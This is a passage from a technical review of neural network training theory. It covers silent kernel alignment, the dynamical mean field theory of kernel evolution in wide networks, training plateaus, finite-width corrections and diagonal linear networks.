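Refitting the readout at time 3 would reveal a change in the representation that the loss doesn't show. The unit's activation w·x is already almost proportional to the label, but about ten times too small. Changing the output weight from 0.1 to 9.9 would remove 99% of the loss, whereas at time 0 no output weight would have reduced it.

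The kernel alignment in this example stops at 0.894 because the kernel has a second term, ‖a‖² x·x′, which grows but does not rotate toward the task direction. With more inputs, the maximum alignment is much lower. For 100 whitened inputs, the alignment of a two-layer linear network rises only from 0.10 to 0.20, even though its hidden units end up responding only to the task direction. Kernel alignment can therefore be low even when the representation has rotated completely toward the task direction.

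The kernel's eigenvalue along β, which sets how fast the network learns in that direction, grows from 0.0001 to 2 during training, a factor of 20,000. The turning of w accounts for a factor of 2, and the growth of the weights accounts for a factor of 10,000. So in this network, the plateau ends mainly because the weights grow, while the turning mainly affects which features the network learns.

### The trained network as a kernel machine

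Silent alignment has a consequence for the function that the network learns. Suppose the kernel has the form g(t)K∞(x, x′) from the moment the output begins to move, where K∞ is the final kernel and g(t) is its changing scale. The prediction equation becomes

df(x)/dt = g(t) Σᵢ K∞(x, xᵢ) (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))

The factor g(t) disappears from the equation if one measures time by the accumulated value of g instead of by the clock. What remains is training with a fixed kernel. If the output starts near zero, the trained function is

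f(x) = k(x)ᵀ K∞⁻¹ y

Here k(x) is the list of values K∞(x, xᵢ) for all training inputs. This is kernel regression. Multiplying K∞ by a constant changes nothing, because the constant cancels between k(x) and the inverse. (If K∞ has no inverse, the pseudoinverse takes its place.)

The argument depends on the kernel changing direction before the loss falls. If the kernel changed direction while the loss was falling, the network would build different parts of its output from different kernels, and in general no single kernel would reproduce the sum. When the change happens earlier, the output accumulated under the previous kernels is too small to matter.

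This network is a kernel machine, but unlike in a lazy network, its features have changed completely and its kernel depends on the labels. Finding that kernel, K∞, requires training the network first, so it can't be used to avoid training.

For the linear network with one output, the result is also less informative than it looks, because kernel regression gives the same function with the initial kernel as with the final kernel, K∞. The initial kernel is proportional to x·x′, so regression with it gives the shortest weight vector that fits the training data, which is a linear combination of the training inputs. The spike in K∞ is along the learned weight vector, which is also a linear combination of the training inputs, so it doesn't change the solution. A test that can distinguish the two kernels requires a nonlinear network.

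### Tests on images

There is good reason to expect silent alignment in some nonlinear networks. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying all the weights by a positive constant c multiplies the output and the kernel each by a power of c, so the kernel's shape doesn't change. If all the weights settle into fixed proportions while they are small, their later growth changes only the kernel's scale. Experiments are needed to determine whether the weights settle early enough.

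Atanasov and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on 1,000 whitened images to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. The kernel's alignment with the labels rose and levelled off by about t = 50, while the kernel's scale and the loss did not start to change until near t = 300. On test images, kernel regression with the final kernel closely matched the trained network's outputs, but regression with the initial kernel did not, so in this case the learned kernel contains something that the initial one lacks.

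They repeated the experiment with 1,000 whitened CIFAR-10 images from two classes and again saw the kernel align before the loss fell. However, whitening changes data like these drastically. Each image has 3,072 numbers. If the whitening is computed from only 1,000 images, all the training inputs end up at right angles to one another, so two photographs of cars are no more alike than a car and an aeroplane. A result on such inputs provides little evidence about how early alignment happens on natural images.

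Their third network was a Wide-ResNet, a convolutional network with many channels in each layer, which they trained on 100 CIFAR-10 images. The alignment finished rising before the kernel began to grow appreciably, and the final kernel's predictions correlated strongly with the network's own. This is the most realistic architecture of the three, but 100 images is a very small training set. Fort and colleagues' measurements suggest that in full-scale training, however, the kernel keeps changing and improving for tens of epochs.

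*The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (2024) notes that the original tests covered a relatively small class of realistic tasks. It extends them and reports silent alignment in nonlinear networks on realistic, unwhitened data. Silent alignment therefore does not strictly require whitened data in practice, although the theory for correlated inputs shows why whitening helps.

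### Deeper networks

With two layers, one can lengthen the plateau without delaying alignment. That no longer works from three layers on, because the early equations stop being linear. A simple chain of m layers, each with the same single weight w, shows the reason. Its output for an input of 1 is wᵐ, and while the output is small the weight follows

dw/dt = s wᵐ⁻¹

For m = 2, the weight's relative growth rate is s, whatever its size. For m = 3, the relative rate is sw, so a smaller weight grows proportionally more slowly, and any hidden direction that has to outgrow the others takes longer to do so when the initial weights are smaller.

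With three layers, s = 1 and an initial weight of 0.01, the early solution is w = 1/(100 − t). The weight doubles by t = 50 and grows tenfold by t = 90, when the output is only 0.001 and the loss has fallen by 0.2%. The output passes one half near t = 99. With an initial weight of 0.001, the weight grows tenfold by t = 900 and the output passes one half near t = 999. The first tenfold growth always takes up about 90% of the plateau.

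Atanasov and colleagues found by the same method that alignment time and learning time scale the same way with σ in deeper linear networks. The alignment can still be silent, because the output is very small while the weights align, but the kernel aligns late in the plateau rather than near its beginning. If training stops halfway through the plateau, the features may have barely changed, even if the network would have become well aligned before the loss fell.

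Depth also makes the final alignment stronger. Shan and Bordelon calculated that for a linear network with L hidden layers and one output, the trained kernel is proportional to

xᵀ[I + L bbᵀ]x′

Each additional layer adds another copy of the spike, because the gradient with respect to every layer except the first passes through the learned features. With 100 whitened inputs, a network with four hidden layers reaches an alignment of 0.45, compared with 0.20 for one hidden layer. Shan and Bordelon tested this prediction in ReLU networks of different depths trained on handwritten digits. The networks started with similar alignments, and the deeper ones finished with higher alignments.

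### Several outputs

A network with several outputs usually has to learn several modes of different strengths. Under whitened data, mode k, with strength sₖ, aligns in a time of order 1/sₖ, so weaker modes take longer to align. The strongest mode reaches half its final size at time of about (1/2s₁) ln(2s₁/q). Atanasov and colleagues point out that the whole kernel can align silently only if the weakest mode aligns before the network learns the strongest one.

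This requirement quickly becomes extreme as the ratio between the strongest and weakest modes grows. Suppose a mode counts as aligned after a time of 3/sₖ. If the strongest mode is three times as strong as the weakest, ln(2s₁/q) must exceed 18, so q must be below about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of s₁. If it is ten times as strong, the logarithm must exceed 60, and q must be below about 2 × 10⁻²⁶ of s₁. The plateau would still be only a few times longer than in the first case, but ordinary training starts with far larger weights. For most tasks with many outputs, the kernel will still be turning toward weak modes when the loss starts to fall.

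Even when every mode aligns early enough, the kernel's eigenvalues grow one after another, rather than together, as the loss falls in steps. The eigenvectors stay fixed, but the normalized alignment can keep changing because it depends on the relative sizes of the eigenvalues.

A network with several outputs has a separate kernel for each one, and in nonlinear networks these kernels can align with different labels. Shan and Bordelon trained ReLU networks on the ten digits and found that each output's kernel aligned most strongly with its own digit, an effect they called kernel specialization. In a simplified task with well-separated clusters of inputs, they calculated that the part of the kernel due to the input weights grows about twice as fast toward an output's own labels as toward those of the other outputs. The part due to the output weights is the same for all outputs, so it cannot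 specialize. They also showed that linear networks don't specialize, under a weak symmetry assumption about the targets. Baratin and colleagues had measured an average over all the outputs' kernels, which cannot show whether specialization has happened.

### Correlated inputs

The most important limit for real data concerns the inputs. Let Σ be their covariance matrix, which for whitened data is the identity. The equation for the input weights is now

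dW/dt = a (β − Wᵀa)ᵀ Σ

While the output is small, this is dW/dt = a(Σβ)ᵀ. The features turn toward Σβ, the direction that correlates best with the labels, instead of toward β, the direction that generates them. If the labels depend equally on two inputs and one varies more, the features initially give more weight to the more variable input.

To fit all the data, the network must eventually have Wᵀa = β, so its features must turn again. They can't do so silently, because the gradient changes direction only as the error falls. As the network fits the part of the labels that the high-variance input explains, the remaining error points more and more toward the other input.

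Suppose the two inputs are uncorrelated, with variances 4 and 1, and β = (1, 1)/√2. Then Σβ points along (4, 1), which is 31° away from β. A network whose features stayed in that direction could remove 89% of the initial loss by choosing the best output weights. To remove the other 11%, it would have to turn its features 31° to align with β. With variances of 2 and 1, the angle is 18°.

Atanasov and colleagues examined the effect in a ReLU network by only partially whitening its inputs. Silent alignment weakened as the whitening became less complete, because several timescales in the data then overlap. The kernel keeps changing direction while the loss falls, so the argument for kernel regression with the final kernel no longer applies.

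In the theory, unwhitened data doesn't always disrupt silent alignment. If β is an eigenvector of Σ, Σβ and β have the same direction, so the kernel doesn't need to turn twice, however unequal the input variances are. The same holds approximately when the labels depend mostly on inputs with similar variances. This may be why *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* found silent alignment on unwhitened data. The amount of turning depends on the task, so the input variances alone aren't enough to predict it.

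### Large training steps

All these derivations use gradient flow, but finite training steps can also align a kernel through a different mechanism. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) describes experiments in which networks start from the same weights and train at different learning rates until they reach roughly the same loss. Larger learning rates shifted the labels' overlap toward the kernel's leading eigenvectors. In one run, this shift happened while the sharpness decreased. Sharpness is the largest curvature of the loss, and it limits how large a step gradient descent can take without overshooting.

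The networks had nearly equal losses at the end, so their different alignments must come from the paths they took. Baratin and colleagues had noticed a related effect in VGG19 when they measured the kernel's effective rank, which reflects how many directions share the kernel's total strength. When they lowered the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.003, the effective rank still fell early in training but levelled off about three times higher.

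## Dynamical mean field theory of the evolving kernel, 2022

The silent alignment calculation assumes very small initial weights and applies mainly to linear networks. A year after publishing it with a third researcher, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022) presented a theory for nonlinear networks of any depth, trained on any small set of examples and with any amount of feature learning. *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* predicts how the kernel of a very wide network changes during training without following individual weights.

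Bordelon and Pehlevan used dynamical mean field theory (DMFT), which physicists developed for spin glasses, magnets with random interactions. In a very large system with random connections, the other units affect each unit mainly through averages over all of them. DMFT therefore replaces the system with one typical unit driven by these averages, which must match the averages that many copies of that unit would produce. Bordelon and Pehlevan's order parameters are kernels, whose number doesn't depend on the network's width, unlike Saad and Solla's overlaps between weight vectors, which become more numerous as the width grows.

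### Feature kernels and gradient kernels

The network has L hidden layers with N units each. An input x with d components passes through it as follows:

h¹ = W⁰x/√d, hˡ⁺¹ = Wˡφ(hˡ)/√N, f = w·φ(hᴸ)/(γ√N)

The vector hˡ holds the inputs to the units of layer l, φ is the activation function, and γ is an adjustable constant. All weights are initialized independently from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance one. Training follows gradient flow with a learning rate of γ², so the initial rate of change of the loss does not depend on γ.

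Each layer has two kernels. The feature kernel compares the activations for examples i and j at times t and s:

Φᵢⱼ(t, s) = φ(hᵢ(t))·φ(hⱼ(s))/N

The gradient kernel makes the same comparison for the signals that travel backwards through the network during training:

Gᵢⱼ(t, s) = gᵢ(t)·gⱼ(s)/N, where g = γ√N ∂f/∂h

The entries of g measure how much the output would change if the input to each unit changed slightly.

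Together, the two kinds of kernel determine the neural tangent kernel:

Kᵢⱼ(t) = Σₗ Gˡ⁺¹ᵢⱼ(t, t) Φˡᵢⱼ(t, t), with l running from 0 to L

At the two ends, Φ⁰ᵢⱼ is xᵢ·xⱼ/d and Gᴸ⁺¹ᵢⱼ is 1. The kernel has this form because the gradient for a single weight is the activation below it times the backward signal above it. Multiplying these gradients for two examples and summing over a layer's weights gives a feature kernel times a gradient kernel. For a linear network with one hidden layer, the kernel's two terms are the same as those in the formula (W₁x)·(W₁x′) + ‖W₂‖² x·x′, apart from constants.

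### The feature-learning strength

How far the features move during training depends on the constant

γ₀ = γ/√N

In a network with one hidden layer, the input to the hidden units changes as

dhᵢ/dt = γ₀ Σⱼ (yⱼ − fⱼ)(xᵢ·xⱼ/d) gⱼ

Each unit therefore moves at a speed proportional to γ₀. The output's initial speed doesn't depend on γ₀, because the formula for f divides by γ₀N. If γ₀ is tiny, the network can fit the data before any unit has changed noticeably.

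Networks approach the lazy limit, γ₀ = 0, when γ stays constant while the width N goes to infinity. If γ instead grows in proportion to √N, γ₀ stays constant and the features still change at infinite width. Bordelon and Pehlevan showed that no other scaling with N allows this. They also found that layers wider than the rest change less, since a layer with four times as many units behaves as if γ₀ were half as large.

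### From all the weights to one typical neuron

The derivation begins by splitting each weight matrix into its random initial value and the sum of all later updates. The input to the units of a layer then also has two parts:

hᵢ(t) = χᵢ(t) + γ₀ ∫₀ᵗ ds Σⱼ Δⱼ(s) Φᵢⱼ(t, s) gⱼ(s)

Here Δⱼ(s) = yⱼ − fⱼ(s) is the error on example j at time s, and Φ is the kernel of the layer below. The field χ is what the initial weights would produce from the current activations of the layer below. The integral adds up the effect of the updates and depends on the layer below only through Φ. The backward signal splits in the same way.

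All the randomness is now in χ and its backward counterpart ξ. To find their distribution, Bordelon and Pehlevan calculated a generating function Z, the average of exp(j·χ + v·ξ) over all possible initial weights. Its derivatives with respect to the sources j and v give the means, variances and higher moments of the fields. Because the initial weights are Gaussian, one can carry out the average exactly. Afterwards, the units of a layer depend on one another only through the kernels. If one treats the kernels as variables to integrate over, the N units contribute N identical factors, and the result has the form

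Z = ∫ dΦ dG … exp(N S[Φ, G, …])

The function S, called the action, doesn't depend on N. For large N, exp(NS) is concentrated around the saddle point of S, where S is stationary. This saddle point is unrelated to those of the loss. Loosely speaking, exp(NS) is the relative probability of a set of kernels. Kernels for which S is 0.01 below its value at the saddle point are 0.37 times as probable as the saddle-point kernels at N = 100, and about 10⁻⁴⁴ times as probable at N = 10,000. In the limit of infinite width, every random initialization therefore gives the same kernels.

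Setting the derivatives of S to zero gives

Φᵢⱼ(t, s) = ⟨φ(hᵢ(t)) φ(hⱼ(s))⟩ and Gᵢⱼ(t, s) = ⟨gᵢ(t) gⱼ(s)⟩

The brackets are averages over a single typical neuron, whose input follows

hᵢ(t) = uᵢ(t) + γ₀ ∫₀ᵗ ds Σⱼ [Aᵢⱼ(t, s) + Δⱼ(s) Φᵢⱼ(t, s)] gⱼ(s)

The field u is a random Gaussian function of time, and its covariance is the feature kernel of the layer below. The integral is a memory term because it depends on the neuron's entire history since training began. The backward signal follows a similar equation, with B in place of A and a Gaussian field r whose covariance is the gradient kernel of the layer above. At γ₀ = 0 both memory terms vanish, so the neuron's input stays Gaussian and its kernels never change.

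A and B are response functions. A measures how much a unit's activation at time t depends on the backward signal that the unit received at an earlier time s:

Aᵢⱼ(t, s) = (1/γ₀) ⟨∂φ(hᵢ(t))/∂rⱼ(s)⟩

This matters because signals pass up and down through the same initial weights. A unit in the upper layer sends its backward signal to all N units below it, which changes each of them slightly. Those units send their changed activations up through the same weights. The resulting echo along each connection is proportional to the square of its weight, so weights of opposite sign don't cancel each other's echoes. Each echo is of order 1/N, but all N together have a noticeable effect.

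*Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2026), a review of the method, derives such a feedback term more simply, by adding a single unit to a large random system. The new unit shifts every existing unit by order 1/√N, and these shifts act back on the new unit with a delay. For a linear system with random symmetric connections, the response function reproduces Wigner's semicircle law, a classical result about the eigenvalues of random symmetric matrices.

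A and B are unnecessary for networks with one hidden layer, because the layer below the hidden units is the input, which training cannot change. In these networks, the typical neuron starts from random values and then follows an ordinary differential equation.

### Solving the equations

The kernels and the behavior of the typical neuron depend on each other, so Bordelon and Pehlevan solved the equations by alternating between the two. They first guess all the kernels and use them to compute the NTK and the network's predictions over the whole training run. They then draw many random samples of the fields u and r, solve the neuron's equation for each sample, and average the results to re-estimate the kernels and response functions. The new estimates only partly replace the old ones, with a weight of 0.6 in their experiments on deep networks, so that the kernels also retain information from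 earlier samples. A network with three hidden layers usually needed about 15 rounds.

In deep linear networks, the fields remain linear combinations of Gaussian fields, so the equations become matrix equations for the kernels that can be solved without sampling. The inputs can have any correlations, whereas many earlier results for these networks required whitened inputs.

### The exact solution for whitened inputs

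For a linear network with one hidden layer and whitened inputs, the theory reduces to a single differential equation. Whitened means that the matrix of inner products xᵢ·xⱼ/d is the identity, so the training inputs are orthogonal. The error then always points along the label vector. Let y be the length of the label vector and D the length of the error, so that y − D is the part of the labels the network has learned.

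Two kernel quantities matter: H_y, the feature kernel's eigenvalue along the labels, and G, the gradient kernel, which is a single number here. They follow

dH_y/dt = dG/dt = 2γ₀² D(y − D) and dD/dt = −(H_y + G)D

H_y and G both start at 1 and change at the same speed, so they stay equal. The combination H_y² − γ₀²(y − D)² never changes, which one can check by differentiating it. It starts at 1, and therefore

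H_y = √(1 + γ₀²(y − D)²) and dD/dt = −2 √(1 + γ₀²(y − D)²) D

At γ₀ = 0 the error decays as e^(−2t), as it would with a fixed kernel. For large γ₀, the kernel grows along the labels as the network learns, which speeds up learning further. In every other direction the feature kernel keeps its initial eigenvalue of 1, so with P examples its alignment with the labels is

A = H_y/√(H_y² + P − 1)

The table applies these formulas to ten examples with y = 1. Its figures are calculated from the published equations and are not experimental results. The loss is proportional to D².

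| γ₀ | Fall in loss | Time t | γ₀t | H_y | Feature-kernel alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 0.0015 | 1.51 | 10.1 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.0034 | 3.36 | 293 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 98% | 0.0047 | 4.70 | 859 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 2% | 0.0051 | 0.0051 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.171 | 0.171 | 1.04 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 98% | 0.845 | 0.845 | 1.32 | 0.40 |

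At γ₀ = 1,000, alignment is almost complete by the time the loss has fallen by 2%. The feature kernel's eigenvalue along the labels is then about 10. It grows to 1,000 over the rest of training, but the kernel's shape hardly changes, as in silent alignment.

Silent alignment does not occur at γ₀ = 1. When the loss has fallen by 2%, the alignment is unchanged to four decimal places. It rises only while the network is fitting the data, ending at 0.43. Silent alignment therefore requires a large γ₀, not just some feature learning.

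The full NTK is again less aligned because of its second term. At γ₀ = 1,000, its alignment rises from 0.32 to 0.52 by the time the loss has fallen by 2%, and ends at 0.55.

When the error in this example is measured as a fraction of y, the equations depend on γ₀ and y only through their product. Ten labels of ±1 have a length of √10, so the first four rows of the table apply to them at γ₀ ≈ 316. The equations also depend on the labels only through their length. When the inputs are at right angles to one another, a network therefore aligns with random labels exactly as fast as with meaningful ones, so the alignment doesn't show that the network has found a pattern it could use on new data.

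### Where the plateau comes from

The solution has no plateau as a function of t. The loss starts to fall at the same speed for every γ₀, and a larger γ₀ only makes it accelerate sooner. On a time axis from 0 to 1, the loss for γ₀ = 1,000 would appear to drop at once, because it has fallen 98% by t = 0.0047.

A plateau appears when one measures time in units of 1/γ₀, the time it takes the features to change substantially. Writing τ for γ₀t and m for the learned part y − D, the equation becomes

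dm/dτ = 2 √(1/γ₀² + m²) (y − m)

Initially, m is zero and changes at a rate of only 2y/γ₀. As γ₀ goes to infinity, this rate goes to zero and the equation becomes dm/dτ = 2m(y − m), which describes a single mode of a deep linear network. Bordelon and Pehlevan point out that m = 0 is then an unstable fixed point, so m has to start slightly away from zero to give a realistic learning curve. For large but finite γ₀, the exact solution soon behaves as if m had started at 1/(2γ₀).

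Increasing γ₀ lengthens the plateau on this scale without delaying the alignment. At γ₀ = 1,000,000, the alignment again reaches 0.96 at τ ≈ 1.5, but the loss has fallen by only 0.002% by then and doesn't fall by 2% until τ ≈ 4.96. The network then takes another 3.2 units to remove 98% of the loss, the same as at γ₀ = 1,000.

A large γ₀ is equivalent to small initial weights. Dividing all weights by √(γ₀N) turns this network into the one in the silent alignment calculation, where the initial squared length of the output weights is q = 1/γ₀ and the time is τ. Both calculations give the same time for the network to learn half of the labels, τ ≈ 3.80 for γ₀ = 1,000.

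### Plateaus in deep networks on images

The linear example suggests that raising γ₀ alone could produce plateaus in ordinary networks. *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* tests this with values of γ₀ (written γ in the paper) from 0.00001 to 100,000. The experiments cover fully connected and convolutional networks, 18-layer residual networks and vision transformers. The networks trained on enlarged versions of the MNIST digit and CIFAR-10 photograph datasets, and on TinyImageNet photographs with heavy random alterations. They received fresh examples at each step, so memorization of a small training set does not distort the loss curves.

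At very large γ₀, the loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped, sometimes in several steps. In one such run, the last layer's kernel aligned silently. Networks with different large values of γ₀ had very similar loss curves early in training when time was measured as ηt/γ₀, where η is the learning rate and t now counts steps. This rescaled time corresponds to τ in the linear example.

The length of a plateau in training steps also depends on the highest stable learning rate η. For large γ₀ and a network with L weight matrices, this rate grows as γ₀^(2/L). The number of steps it takes for the features to change substantially is proportional to γ₀/η, so the plateau must last at least about γ₀^(1−2/L) steps, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. With two weight matrices, this minimum hardly depends on γ₀. With four, it grows as √γ₀, so increasing γ₀ a hundredfold makes it about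 ten times longer. For any fixed number of steps, there is a value of γ₀ above which a deep network is still on its plateau when training ends.

This can make strong feature learning look worse than it is. In short runs, accuracy was best at an intermediate γ₀ and lower above it. With longer training this decline disappeared, and networks with large γ₀ usually did at least as well as those with γ₀ = 1, although the gains became small beyond some point. Earlier experiments that reused a fixed training set found that strong feature learning can reduce accuracy. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since fresh data removes the risk of overfitting.

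### How well the theory predicts real networks

Bordelon and Pehlevan compared their numerical solution with a network that had three hidden layers of 2,500 tanh units and was trained on ten CIFAR-10 images. The theory correctly predicted the loss curves for different values of γ₀, the distribution of the units' inputs before and after training, and the kernels of every layer throughout training.

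They then repeated the comparison for networks of different widths at the same γ₀. At widths of about 500 and above, the kernels agreed almost perfectly with the theory. In narrower networks, the errors were largest in the later layers for the feature kernels and in the early layers for the gradient kernels, because random deviations build up as features pass forward through the network and gradients pass backward.

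The theory also predicted how the distribution of the units' inputs changes shape in a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 ReLU units. The distribution stayed close to Gaussian for small γ₀ but became lopsided and heavy-tailed for large γ₀, so a minority of units responded far more strongly than the rest. Approximations that assume Gaussian units would not capture this change.

Solving the equations for a convolutional network on a full dataset would take too much computation, so Bordelon and Pehlevan tested the theory's prediction that wide networks of different widths should train in the same way if they have the same γ₀. They trained convolutional networks with 250 and 500 channels per layer to distinguish two CIFAR-10 classes. At equal γ₀, the loss curves and the alignment of the last layer's feature kernel were nearly the same for both widths. Networks with higher γ₀ learned faster,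 and their kernels changed more. In deeper versions with six hidden layers, the loss curves still matched, but the feature kernels of the later layers differed more between the two widths. The final accuracy of these deeper networks hardly depended on γ₀, although their kernels had changed by very different amounts.

These experiments support the claim that γ₀ controls feature learning in wide networks. However, comparing only two widths can't show how close either network is to the infinite-width limit, because both might deviate from it in similar ways.

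### Why simpler approximations fail

Before this theory, researchers often described feature learning by calculating small corrections to the lazy limit. In an expansion in powers of γ₀, the first correction to the kernels is proportional to γ₀². The relative change in the NTK is proportional to γ₀²L, so deeper networks learn more features at the same γ₀.

In the whitened linear network, such a correction is accurate only when γ₀y is small. At the end of training H_y is √(1 + γ₀²y²), and its first correction gives 1 + ½γ₀²y². For y = 1, the true value is 1.41 and the approximation is 1.5 at γ₀ = 1, but at γ₀ = 1,000 they are about 1,000 and 500,001. Adding more terms doesn't help, because the series converges only for γ₀y < 1. The expansion also can't describe silent alignment, and it gives a learning time that doesn't shrink as γ₀ grows, whereas the real learning time is roughly proportional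 to 1/γ₀.

Another simplification is to set A and B to zero, which treats the forward-pass and backward-pass weights as independent. This works well early in training and for small γ₀, but it underestimated how much the kernels changed in a linear network with five hidden layers at γ₀ = 1.5. Bordelon and Pehlevan also compared the fixed kernel, the first correction in γ₀ and the full theory with a real network of the same depth at γ₀ = 1. Only the full theory followed the network's loss and kernels closely.

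### Kernel regression without silent alignment

Silent alignment implies that the trained network is equivalent to kernel regression with its final kernel. Bordelon and Pehlevan reached almost the same result in a way that doesn't depend on when the kernel turns. Their approach requires weight decay, a penalty of strength λ that constantly pulls all weights toward zero.

Training stops changing the weights θ when the pull of the data balances the penalty:

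Σⱼ (yⱼ − f(xⱼ)) γ²∇f(xⱼ) = λθ

In a ReLU network with L hidden layers and no bias terms, multiplying all weights by c multiplies the output by c^κ, with κ = L + 1. It follows that θ·∇f(x) = κf(x). Taking the inner product of both sides of the balance equation with ∇f(x) therefore gives

Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ)(yⱼ − f(xⱼ)) = λκ f(x)

Solving this for f gives f(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + λκI)⁻¹y, where k(x) is the vector of values K(x, xⱼ). This is kernel regression with the final NTK and a penalty. The derivation uses only the end of training, so the result holds even if the kernel kept changing direction while the loss fell. So for a network trained to this balance, a match with its final kernel is not evidence of silent alignment.

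In the lazy limit at infinite width, weight decay eventually shrinks both the kernel and the output to zero. With strong enough feature learning, the network can instead settle at a solution where both stay nonzero. In experiments with ReLU networks, a higher γ₀ led to a lower final loss and a kernel more aligned with the target.

### Cost and missing rigour

The kernels compare every pair of examples at every pair of times. With P examples and T time steps, each kernel is a matrix with PT rows and columns, so storing it takes memory of order P²T², and the matrix calculations take time of order P³T³. Training a real network of width N takes time of order PN²T, so solving the theory takes less time than training the network only if N is much larger than PT. PT is 1,000 for 10 examples and 100 steps, but it is a million for 1,000 examples and 1,000 steps, and no one trains layers nearly that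 wide.

The theory is thus mainly a tool for understanding small cases, and the solved linear example is useful because its equations don't get harder to solve with more examples. Zhou and colleagues likewise note that the number of order parameters grows with the number of samples and time steps. Networks with one hidden layer are also much easier to treat, since the theory requires their kernels only at equal times.

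Bordelon and Pehlevan acknowledge that their derivation isn't a complete proof, because it relies on heuristic methods from physics. But there is good evidence that the equations are correct. They match the simulations, and at γ₀ = 1 they agree with a description of infinitely wide networks that Yang and Hu had derived by a different method, tensor programs.

A more serious limitation for the study of plateaus is that P and the training time must stay fixed while N goes to infinity. In Saad and Solla's networks, the plateau ended when a small random difference between the units had grown exponentially. If the initial difference is of order 1/√N, it takes a time proportional to ln N to become large. At infinite width it would start at zero and stay there at any fixed time, so the infinite-width equations would predict that a plateau that ends only through such a difference never ends. By contrast,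 the whitened linear network escapes its plateau even at infinite width, and the plateau's length depends on γ₀.

### Finite width

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, extended the theory to large but finite width N. They found that the kernels and predictions from different random initializations scatter around the infinite-width result by order 1/√N, and that their average over initializations shifts by order 1/N.

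The calculation treats the kernel's fluctuations and the predictions together, because each affects the other. If a kernel is too small at the start, the error falls too slowly, which changes how the features grow. In the lazy limit, the kernel is random but fixed, so the predictions no longer affect it. For that case, the calculated scatter in the predictions agreed well with the scatter observed across 500 ReLU networks with 100 hidden units, trained on ten examples.

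Stronger feature learning brought networks closer to the infinite-width limit. In networks with one hidden layer, it reduced the scatter in both the final kernel and the final predictions. In deeper networks with large γ₀, the kernels' scatter can build up strongly from layer to layer, but the task-dependent part of the feature kernels grows faster. Larger training sets worsened finite-width effects, and stronger feature learning partly offset this.

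Convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 showed the limits of the infinite-width description. As predicted, wider and more richly trained networks differed less from one another. However, finite width also substantially changed training time, even after the researchers averaged the predictions of many networks, which removes the random variation between them. They attributed the remaining difference to a change in the average kernel. An infinite-width calculation may therefore predict the right sequence of events in a practical network but the wrong plateau length. The first correction in 1/N also seemed to be insufficient for larger training sets and more realistic tasks.

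Huang and Deng (2027), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, describe the effects of finite width and finite data as the main frontier for theories of this kind. One approach is to let the number of examples grow with the network instead of holding it fixed. *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (2025) does this for deep linear networks with random data, and its equations are easier to solve than the 2022 equations and more accurate at finite width.

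## Mean field theory when data and dimension grow together

Bordelon and Pehlevan's 2022 theory keeps the dataset fixed while the width grows, so it cannot predict how a plateau changes with the amount of data. In the case they solve, datasets of ten and a thousand examples give the same plateau if their label vectors have the same norm. That case also cannot cover datasets with more examples than input dimensions, because its inputs are orthogonal and a d-dimensional space contains at most d mutually orthogonal nonzero vectors.

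In a different limit, the number of examples n and the input dimension d both go to infinity while their ratio δ = n/d stays fixed, so the equations depend on the amount of data. Chance correlations in the training data then remain comparable in size to real ones, so the theory can describe fitting the data and learning the task separately. If n grew much faster than d, the correlations in the training data would match the true ones, and training error would equal test error. If n grew much more slowly, the data would leave almost all of the weights undetermined. DMFT still applies, but the average is now over random training examples.

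### Diagonal linear networks

Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks*, worked out this limit for a network f(x) = w·x with

w = ½(u² − v²)

The squares apply to each entry separately. Training changes u and v, whose entries all start at α, so the output starts at zero. (Setting a = (u + v)/√2 and b = (u − v)/√2 gives the more familiar form w = ab.) The labels are w*·x plus noise, and the loss is the squared error plus a penalty of strength λ on the squared entries of u and v.

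DMFT replaces the d coordinates with one typical coordinate. Chance correlations in the data act on it as a random force, and it also has a memory term because training reuses the same examples. With unlimited data, both effects vanish and leave

dw/dt = −√(w² + α⁴e^(−2λt)) (w − w*) − λw

The square root equals ½(u² + v²), half the neural tangent kernel's strength along this coordinate. It starts at α², so the initial kernel is small when α is small.

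Take λ = 0 and a positive w*. While w is much smaller than w*, the equation is approximately dw/dt = w*√(w² + α⁴), and its solution is w = α² sinh(w*t). This soon grows as ½α²e^(w*t), which reaches the size of w* at

t ≈ (1/w*) ln(2w*/α²) = (2/w*) ln(1/α) + (1/w*) ln(2w*)

The term with ln(1/α) dominates for small α. For w* = 1 and α = 0.01, the time is about 9.9, and each further tenfold reduction in α adds 4.6.

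The kernel begins to align with the task well before then. Its strength along a coordinate grows as cosh(w*t), so by t = 3 it is ten times as large for a coordinate with w* = 1 as for one with w* = 0. At that point w is only 0.001, and the loss has fallen by 0.2%. Nishiyama and Imaizumi call this period the search phase.

At λ = 0 the equation has the same form as the one for the wide linear network with whitened inputs, dm/dτ = 2√(1/γ₀² + m²)(y − m), except that α² replaces 1/γ₀ and t = 2τ. In the wide network with γ₀ = 1,000, m reached half of y at τ ≈ 3.80, so a coordinate with w* = 1 and α² = 0.001 reaches one half at t ≈ 7.60. In the wide network m describes the whole label vector, but here each coordinate follows its own copy of the equation, so the loss can fall in steps.

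With finite data, chance correlations add a Gaussian term to w* during the search phase. Its variance is (ρ² + σ²)/δ, where ρ² is the mean squared entry of w* and σ² is the variance of the label noise. Suppose a tenth of the entries of w* are 1, the rest are 0, and the labels have no noise. With ten examples per dimension (δ = 10), the chance term has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the relevant coordinates stand out. With half an example per dimension (δ = 0.5), the standard deviation is 0.45, and about 2.5% of the irrelevant coordinates start growing at least as fast as a typical relevant one.

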